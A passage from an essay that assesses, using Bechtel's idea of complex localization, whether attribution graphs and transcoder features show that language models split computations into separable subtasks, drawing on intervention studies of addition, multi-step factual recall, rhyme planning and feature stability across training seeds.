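| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

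The explanation has 55 parts partly because of the pruning threshold chosen. A different threshold would give 27 or 236 parts for the same computation. Pruning also provides some evidence that influence is concentrated in a small group of nodes, while many others contribute a little. If all nodes had equal influence, keeping 80% of the influence would require 80% of the nodes, not a tenth of them. On this prompt, 27 nodes are enough for a completeness of 0.58, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.87 takes another 181.

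The measure ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. A feature that adds 3.0 to an output along one path and subtracts 3.0 along another ranks as highly influential, even though removing it may change nothing. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) instead traces back only the positive contributions. This avoids counting suppression as support, but it leaves out features that work by suppressing others. The two rules can therefore select different parts from the same set of edges.

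### What the form of the graph assumes

Every attribution graph is sequential, or "linear" in Bechtel's sense, because its edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. It is also additive, because each feature's input is the sum of separate contributions, so apart from the thresholds it is linear in the mathematical sense too. Complex localization assumes this sequential, additive organization.

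But the form of the graph cannot show that a model is organized as complex localization requires, because researchers would get a graph of this form whatever the model's organization. Even a CLT with random features would give a graph with no loops, in which the edges into each feature add up exactly to that feature's input, yet nobody would conclude that the random features perform subtasks.

Biologists also often start by assuming a sequence. In *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, Bechtel (2011) attributes this habit partly to people imagining and describing changes one after another. For example, biologists describe protein synthesis as a series of steps in which the cell copies DNA into RNA, moves the RNA out of the nucleus, uses it to line up amino acids, and folds the resulting chain. Bechtel considers such an account a valuable first approach and argues that scientists have recognized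 departures from sequence only after they had a sequential account to correct. A sequential account becomes inadequate when several parts can alter how another part works, because that part may then do something different each time. Bechtel compares such a part to an orchestra player, whose playing depends on what the others do.

Attribution graphs could be a valuable first approach in the same way. However, they can't represent loops, which a biologist who starts with a sequence can later add to the same diagram. If one feature changes another's effect by redirecting attention, the graph contains only the resulting attention weight. Each graph covers a single token, so it also omits the loop through the text.

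### How much of this form belongs to the model

A defender of the method can reply that a transformer's forward pass is feedforward, so a graph without loops does not hide any feedback between layers. Such a graph therefore does not misrepresent the model in the way that drawing a biological cycle as a straight line misrepresents the cell.

Addition also belongs partly to the model. Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs before applying a nonlinear function, just as a CLT feature does. Ameisen and colleagues show how this limits what a single feature can detect. Suppose a feature receives separate contributions from the two numbers in an addition problem, and let *h*(*x*, *y*) be its total input for *x* + *y*. Then

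*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature will therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and it cannot detect "the sum is 5" in general. The model needs intermediate units that respond to narrower combinations. When such units appear in a graph, they are not just a product of the way researchers drew it, since the model's own neurons face the same limit.

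The reply is more convincing about sequence than about addition. In the original model, attention weights and normalization change when features change, so contributions add up as the graph describes only while those values stay fixed. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* explicitly makes this kind of assumption, treating feature outputs as approximately additive and normalization as linear scaling.

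Even where the reply succeeds, it does not show that the model divides its work into subtasks, because all transformers are feedforward, including any whose features make sense only as a group. The number of steps in a graph is not decisive either, because it depends on the transcoder. For the same model and the same prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

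The stronger part of the defence is that intervening on the original model can show a graph to be wrong. But not every successful intervention supports the graph. Suppose a graph contains a chain from feature A to feature B to feature C. If researchers suppress A while keeping attention frozen, B's input will almost certainly fall as predicted, because the intervention uses the same fixed weights as the edge from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether the change in B then affects C and the output.

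In the invented graph, the fall in F2's input from 2.0 to 0.5 would therefore be weak evidence, and the value of Y would be more informative. If Y fell to 0.4 in the original model, this would support the chain through F2, including its threshold. If Y fell only to 3.4, the model would have lost only F1's direct contribution of 0.6, and the path through F2 would not describe how the model produced its output.

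Researchers can also test a chain of features by holding the intermediate ones fixed. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a word such as "accountant". Changing the features for the planned word had much less effect on the choice when they held the other features fixed, which suggests that the influence runs largely through intermediate features. The form of the graph would also have allowed the planned-word features to affect the choice of article directly.

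## Cases in which features perform separable subtasks

The best evidence that features perform separate subtasks comes from changing some of them in the original model and recording what else changes. If two groups of features perform different subtasks, suppressing one group should disturb the steps that depend on it and leave the other group unchanged.

### How researchers intervene on features

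Researchers usually intervene on a supernode, a group of features they treat as one unit on a given prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, and all three had positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers grouped them. They did this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groups they needed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They settled on labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a group to get the result they expected.

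To suppress a supernode, researchers typically set each of its features to the negative of its original value. Setting the features to zero often isn't enough to change the model's output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the features capture a mechanism only incompletely. They chose the strength by trial. One supernode in the acronym graph had little effect at −1 times its original values but a clear effect at −5 times. Because a reversed feature pushes the model in the opposite direction, the size of the effect does not measure how much the feature normally contributes.

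A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, so researchers also have to choose a range of layers to intervene on. Adding the changed pattern at every layer during the run could count the same effect twice, since layer 3's computation may already depend on the change at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a method they call constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, fix the outputs at those values, and let later MLP layers respond normally. They also keep attention patterns as they were in the original run. For each supernode, they report the end layer that gives the largest effect on the output.

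Some of these choices make a positive result more likely. Picking the most effective range makes an effect on the output easier to find, and fixing attention removes one way two groups of features could influence each other. Since the direct effects between features follow almost automatically, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They found attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so they show that a model can work in a certain way but not how often it does.

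### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Ameisen and colleagues could establish what each feature responds to by running all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The graph has one path for the ones digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. In the ones-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. In the size path, features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to a feature for sums near 92. Both paths lead to features for sums ending in 95.

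Suppressing the ones-digit features of either number suppressed the rest of the ones-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact, including the features for sums near 92. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number had the reverse effect, so each path can fail while the other stays mostly intact.

Haiku answered 98 when the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, and 91 when they suppressed those for the final 9. Both results fit an interpretation in which the magnitude path kept the answer in the nineties and damage to the ones-digit path made the last digit wrong. This supports a division into two subtasks but does not show how the damaged path arrives at a digit. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but would give 92 instead of 91 in the second case, since 6 + 6 = 12. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading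 much into the exact digits.

Better evidence for the lookup feature's subtask comes from text that contains no written addition. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and 36 + 59 again ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, whose last digit matches the replacement feature's label. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and ended at minute 45. Finding the same feature active in such different texts provides the kind of independent identification that localization requires.

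The lookup features may still divide the work more finely than the model does. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues discuss research by Kantamneni and colleagues suggesting that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Transcoder training rewards preserving information but not geometry, so it could "shatter" one smooth operation into many table entries. On this account, the model still calculates magnitude and remainders separately, including the remainder after division by 10, which is the ones digit. The split between magnitude and ones digit is therefore better supported than the split into individual lookup features.

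Neither account matches the method Haiku describes. When asked how it got 95, the model answered that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Bechtel warns against assuming that a system's parts perform the tasks a person would list in advance. His example is the governor on a steam engine, whose arms swing outward as the flywheel speeds up, causing a linkage to begin closing the steam valve. Every part has a task, but the tasks don't correspond to the steps of a computer program that would regulate the same engine. Similarly, the absence of a carrying step in Haiku does not count against localization.

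### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from the Dallas features to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

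Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the groups of features one at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. So one group of features helps the model identify the state and another determines what kind of answer it gives, and the model can still do one of these subtasks when the other is disrupted.

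Suppression alone is open to Gregory's objection about the humming radio. A swap is more informative because we can use the features' labels to predict a specific new answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". Whatever reads the Texas features therefore uses them to select a capital, rather than simply producing "Austin" when they are active. Swapping in a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

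Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with 100 questions of this form, half about US states and half about countries. They had another language model sort the features into supernodes, and it produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 cases. The sorting model saw the prompt, which may have biased it toward producing such a group. But suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling its activation raised it, including on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

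Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried all 2,450 swaps between pairs of the 50 states. They let attention respond to the change, which makes the test harder to pass. The table shows how often the model switched to the target answer, alongside the rates for random features from the same layers and for features chosen only for their high influence in the graph.

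| Type of question | Labelled groups | Random features | High-influence features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a work's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

In three of the four types, the random features lowered the original answer's probability more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the target. Because an answer's probability is easy to lower, a drop is weak evidence of what the suppressed features do.

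For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried every combination of city, state and answer features and counted the swap as successful if any of them worked. Some successful combinations included features that promote the target capital directly, so the 72.8% success rate does not measure how often the model relies on the intermediate state. It does show that the labels identify features with the right effects. The evidence for the order Dallas, Texas, Austin comes mainly from the experiments on single groups.

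The shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin also limits the claim that features perform separable subtasks, because it combines both steps in a single connection, as if the model had memorized the pair. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found both the shortcut and the two-step path in Gemma-2-2B too. A full explanation of the answer therefore includes both paths.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the second line began, rather than only at the end of that line. Features for the sound of "it" activated these word features, which in turn promoted "rabbit" as the final word.

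The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the rabbit features promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the silver moon, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

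In these experiments, the final word depended on features at one position. Steering the same features at other positions had no effect on it. The model could still write a grammatical line after the researchers replaced the plan, so building a line does not depend on one particular plan. But this evidence separates the tasks in only one direction. To show the other, researchers would have to disrupt how the model builds the line without changing its choice of rhyme.

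The steps occur in sequence, but over many passes through the model. Haiku forms the plan at the newline, and each later pass can use it through attention. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they studied. In the other poems, their transcoder may have lacked the relevant features, or the model may not have planned.

Hanna and Ameisen tested how planning depends on model size in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count something as a plan only if it causes the model to produce the later word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it to fit (backward planning). Only the largest model reliably produced "an" rather than "a" before nouns that need it, such as "accountant". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often failed. Multiplying their planned-word features by five improved their answers, while boosting random features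 did not, so these smaller models have parts of the mechanism before they can use it reliably.

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rhymed its couplets about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They found little backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words leading up to it. With the new rhyme still injected, the model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the words it had written under the intervention than after its original words. The Qwen models mostly begin the second line without a plan and retrieve the rhyme from the first line as they approach the end of the second.

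Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, were more positive about small models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3. After a model completed a couplet, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, though the effect was weaker in small models. The studies' results may differ partly because of their tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the preceding words, while Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had only those words to go on.

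The location of the plan also varies between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme from a model's state at the newline, and these worked well for larger models in all three families they studied. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. Every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, relied on the last word of the first line, and the replacement had almost no effect. The larger of these models had information about the rhyme at the newline but did not use it there, so finding information in a part of a model is not enough to assign that part a subtask.

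Even in Gemma-3-27B, no single attention head carried the rhyme to the newline. Replacing the output of one head had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing five switched the rhyme in 46% of completions, so Ma and Rui localized the transfer to a small group of heads. Redundancy would explain the result if the remaining heads kept supplying the original rhyme when the researchers replaced only a few.

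### Several paths to one answer

The two addition paths are distributed processing in the sense that they work in parallel and neither determines the answer alone. If the magnitude path narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and the ones-digit path determines that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95.

A graph with several paths that join still counts as complex localization, because researchers can state what each path contributes and where in the graph it does so. Complex localization rules out feedback between the parts but allows them to form more than one path. Within each path, a later feature uses the result of an earlier one, and the paths then join.

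The last step is partly aggregative, meaning that some of the paths' contributions to the final scores are simply summed. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 directly promotes numbers ending in 5, and the low-precision features directly promote numbers of about the right size. But both paths also feed the features for sums ending in 95, which use the combined result. Suppressing those features spread the model's answers over a wider band of numbers than suppressing the lookup feature did. Ameisen and colleagues describe this organization as a "graph of heuristics", in contrast to the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in earlier work on neurons. Almost no feature represents the full answer before the last layers, which is also evidence against direct localization.

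The same arrangement appears in factual recall. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts from Michael Jordan and promotes basketball over football. Suppressing the source of either path strongly affected the answer but affected the other source much less. The Dallas shortcut, by contrast, leads to the same answer as the two-step path instead of supplying a missing part of the answer.

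### The double-dissociation objection

Much of this evidence is what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which damage to one place impairs one ability but not another, and damage elsewhere does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have used double dissociations to argue, for example, that readers have one route for whole words and another for smaller units. The addition experiments show the same pattern for two abilities, computing the ones digit of the sum and computing its magnitude.

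Guy van Orden and colleagues objected that separate effects need not have separate causes. David Plaut and colleagues had built a single connectionist network for reading that produced double dissociations when damaged. Van Orden and colleagues also argued that the search for pure cases, in which the second ability is completely unharmed, may never end. The language-model cases aren't pure either, because the spared path was only "mostly" intact.

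Bechtel accepts that a double dissociation does not prove that two pathways are completely separate. But he applies his point about damaged networks to Plaut's network, arguing that it showed different deficits because different parts of it did different work. On this view, the objection refutes only the idea that the pathways are fully isolated.

The reply is partly persuasive, but researchers cannot determine what each part does from different deficits alone. The swaps and the reuse of the lookup feature help show this, because researchers can use them to test a proposed subtask by predicting a specific new answer.

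Bechtel's reply also defends localization in general rather than complex localization. The specialized parts he has in mind may modulate one another, as in an integrated system. Haiku's addition paths showed little influence on each other, but Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed in that measurement. If attention could change, suppressing the ones-digit features might also alter the magnitude path, which would make the two paths parts of an integrated system.

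## Whether features correspond to stable parts of the network

The swap experiments assign subtasks to groups of features, but complex localization also requires those features to be parts of the model, not just of the transcoder. If a second transcoder for the same model divided the computation differently, the labels in an attribution graph would describe only one of several possible divisions.

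A feature may correspond to a physical part of the model, such as a neuron or a fixed set of neurons. Or it may correspond to an abstract part, a direction or group of directions that belongs to no particular neuron but that researchers find again with another method or another training run. Bechtel and Richardson allow parts to be scattered, which covers abstract parts too if there is evidence for them beyond the explanation that uses them.

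### Circuits made of neurons

One way to check is to trace a circuit without a transcoder and see whether neurons can replace features. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used neurons as a baseline and found that both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders did substantially better on their metrics. They kept the neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold, but the most active neurons don't always have the most effect on the answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

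Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". To evaluate a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation over a dataset and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *m* is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. *M* is the intact model, *C* is the model with only the circuit's neurons working normally, and ∅ is the model with all neurons set to their averages. If *m* is 4.0 for the intact model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 for ∅, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also tested the model with only the circuit's neurons set to their averages, which should bring the ratio close to 0.

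About 100 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200, fewer than one in 2,000, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features had to be at least as large to be equally faithful. Earlier studies had underrated neurons partly because they used the output of the MLP layer as the baseline, where each number mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used a better method of estimating effects, which freezes attention and normalization much as an attribution graph does.

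This is localization in physical parts, but it resembles direct localization more than complex localization, because the experiment assigns the whole task to a set of 200 neurons without showing what each one contributes. The neurons also interact a great deal. When Arora and colleagues removed connections as well, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, or roughly 100 per starting neuron. So even a small set of parts can be a poor example of near-decomposability.

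For subtasks, the better evidence is their version of the Dallas experiment, on the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. From these they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in an earlier project. These formed six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer as one would expect from the group's label. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

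Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in Haiku with a CLT. Arora and colleagues used a different model and different units, so the agreement is good evidence that language models divide this question into these steps. It is weaker evidence about the individual neurons, because Arora and colleagues were following the earlier study and knew which groups to expect when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. Some of the neurons also fit their labels only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

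One neuron in the "say a capital" group is stronger evidence for a stable part. Its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied only this neuron's activation on 50 questions like the Dallas one, and in most of them they could change the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron has a similar effect on many prompts, and it is part of the model whether or not anyone traces a circuit. This is the closest the evidence comes to localizing a subtask in a single physical part, although other neurons in the group also contribute to the same step.

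### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Neurons and transcoder features may give similar circuits because some of the features are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs of the same model built from neurons and from per-layer transcoders, and noticed that many features matched a neuron that was active on the same text, promoted the same tokens and had similar connections.

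The neurons of most recent open models are slightly more complicated than the kind described earlier. Each takes two weighted sums of its input, *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, and has the activation

*a*ᵢ = σ(*g*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ,

where σ is a nonlinear function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to *g*ᵢ for large positive ones. A strong activation can be positive or negative. In either case, the neuron is then sensitive mainly to one direction in its input, which is the sum of its two weight vectors for positive activations and their difference for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units.

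They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one such unit. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Chance can't explain matches this close, because two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream almost never have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

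Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders. Neuron features account for 58% to 83% of feature activations two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, with the highest share in the largest model. Under the stricter threshold, neuron features average more than half of activations over the second half of the model in seven of the 13 transcoders, but only 14% in one. They make up a smaller share of each transcoder's dictionary (the full set of features it has learned) than of its activations, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features.

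Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% of the feature nodes for every transcoder tested except one, where the share is about 38%. In the first third, they make up no more than 33%, and the share falls when researchers prune the graph more strictly. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers respond to a larger number of unrelated things, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

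A transcoder can produce the right output without responding to changes in its input as the MLP layer does. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two networks' Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a transcoder it is a sum over the active features,

*J* = Σ*f* *d*_f_ *e*_f_ᵀ,

where *e*_f_ is the encoder vector of feature *f* and *d*_f_ its decoder vector. Each feature contributes its own term, so researchers can calculate the Jacobian for any subset of features and compare it with the MLP layer's.

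In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The neuron features alone reached about the same value, while the other features reached only about 0.05. Even 0.3 is not a close match, and in the late layers of the six Gemma 3 transcoders tested this way, an equal number of the model's own neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher. When the transcoder responds to small changes as the original layer does, it does so mostly by imitating neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not measure whether the two networks also respond alike to larger interventions, such as switching off a feature.

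Many features late in a model, then, correspond to physical parts. But a neuron feature corresponds to its neuron when the neuron is strongly active, since the feature is active only about a third as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 could tell apart the strongest activations of neurons about as well as those of transcoder features, but it did worse with neurons when the examples included weaker activations. This fits Ylikoski's point that a part need not have one exclusive use, because the same neuron can have a clear task in some contexts and take part in others.

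Some of the remaining features are useful because no neuron matches them. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single feature or neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected each pair. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. In another example, the model translated the Russian word for "red" using three neurons that each responded to several things, and the transcoder combined neurons into features specifically for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether these features are abstract parts of the model or convenient summaries of activity that the model does not use as a unit.

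The evidence comes mainly from per-layer transcoders on dense base models, which have no chat training and use all their neurons on every token. Results for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through a few of many smaller MLPs, are only preliminary. In two small cross-layer transcoders, neuron features wrote little to later layers, and features that relied more on their cross-layer decoders matched neurons less well. Anthropic's graphs rely heavily on features that write across layers, so they may contain fewer physical parts than these results suggest.

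### Training the dictionary again

A transcoder begins training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If its features are parts of the model, training with another seed should produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with sparse autoencoders. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. They concluded that such a set of features is a useful way to break down a model's activity but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

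Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in a second transcoder.

| Features in the dictionary | Recur under another seed | Match a neuron | Do both | Share of activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
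| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

The number of recurring features only slightly more than doubled when the dictionary became about 30 times larger. The largest dictionary has 22,000 recurring features, which is close to the layer's 20,480 units if the positive and negative activations of its 10,240 neurons count separately. But fewer than half of those features match a neuron, so the similarity is partly a coincidence. Recurring features are active more often than others, yet they account for only 13.7% of activations in the largest dictionary. The rest come from features with no close counterpart in the second transcoder.

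These transcoders use a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features, here 64, active at each token. In a TopK dictionary of 262,000 features, many of the features that match no neuron barely changed during training. The median cosine similarity between their trained encoders and their random starting values was 0.48, compared with nearly 0 for features that match a neuron. Similarly, Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders did well with directions held close to random values.

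Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized the encoders with neuron directions instead of random ones. Training reached the same loss sooner, and 92% of the features ended with an encoder fairly similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization. The two dictionaries imitate the layer equally well but divide it into different features. Reconstruction and sparsity therefore do not determine which features a TopK transcoder learns, and the features that do not recur are poor evidence for parts of either kind.

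JumpReLU transcoders, the type Ameisen and colleagues used, are more stable. In a JumpReLU dictionary of 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred under another seed and only 13,000 matched a neuron, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching one. These are the best candidates for abstract parts in this experiment. In a separate JumpReLU run, most of the features that were ever active had moved well away from their starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski left identifying the recurring features to future work.

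In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at features that do not recur. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order so that only the starting weights differed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

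The average of 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30% because the GPT-2 dictionaries had only 16,384 features and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoders. The type of autoencoder also affects stability. An older type with a simpler sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the model's activity less accurately.

When the same procedure was run on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, few of the features were stable, so the stable features of the trained model reflect something that GPT-2 learned. Automatic labelling would not have revealed this difference, because features from the random model could also receive high interpretability scores. A sensible label is therefore not enough to show that a feature is part of the model.

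Stable features also had more effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstruction, then removed four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to both. Pruning an attribution graph by influence may therefore remove many unstable features, though all these seed tests used dictionaries trained on one layer at a time, not cross-layer transcoders.

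Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run, even though the individual directions changed, so these features were not simply noise. To show how this can happen, they built an artificial example with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 under nearly every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe activity within a plane, and each run produced a different set.

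In a case like this, the plane is a stable abstract part, but the features within it are not. For GPT-2, however, the region is too large to localize much, since the unstable features effectively used about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. To assign a subtask to the region, researchers would have to find smaller groups within it that also recur.

### Splitting and grouping

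Features can also change when researchers make the dictionary larger. Several narrower features may replace a general one, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, a general feature for US cities might then respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

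If "say 'during'" is a subtask in Haiku, no single feature in the CLT corresponds to it. Researchers therefore combine features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by what mattered on the prompt, such as being active in similar contexts, promoting the same tokens or having similar connections. They generally wanted the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later features in the same direction. A feature could belong even if it was mainly about something else. For example, their Michael Jordan supernode included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

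Supernodes solve the problem of features that are too narrow, but they make it harder to identify parts of the network independently of the graph. Researchers who group features by their similar connections in a graph can't then cite the group as evidence for the graph's structure. Different features may also be active on the next prompt, so a supernode drawn for one prompt may not exist on another. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalizes.

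Automatic grouping can make the criteria explicit. Ameisen and colleagues had clustered features by their decoders or by their connections, but found these methods insufficient. Patel and colleagues relied on a language model's judgement instead, while Birardi and Paulo used fixed rules based on how a feature behaves on other prompts. For each attribution graph, their method uses a language model to list the main concepts in the prompt and write four or five short sentences about them. The program then records where each feature is active in these sentences, assigns it one of four roles, and merges features that have the same role and name.

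One feature from the Dallas prompt shows why the extra sentences help. On the original prompt it was most active on the word "is", which might suggest that it represents that verb. In the other sentences it was also active on "the" and "as", and most strongly just before the word "capital", so the program named it "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A hand-annotated graph used 21 features in five groups. The automatic groups had a completeness score of 0.83, against 0.70 for the hand-made ones. Birardi and Paulo also used each set to switch the model's answer to Austin on questions about the other 49 states. The automatic groups succeeded on 40 states and the hand-made groups on 38, while random features never succeeded. The hand-made groups supplied only the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, because nobody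 had annotated graphs for the other states.

The close result suggests that a group's exact membership matters little for this kind of intervention, since a few well-chosen features can have almost as much effect as hundreds. This supports the view that the parts are abstract, with clear centres and uncertain boundaries, which is compatible with Bechtel and Richardson's vocabulary. It also means that a successful swap cannot show which of two groupings is correct.

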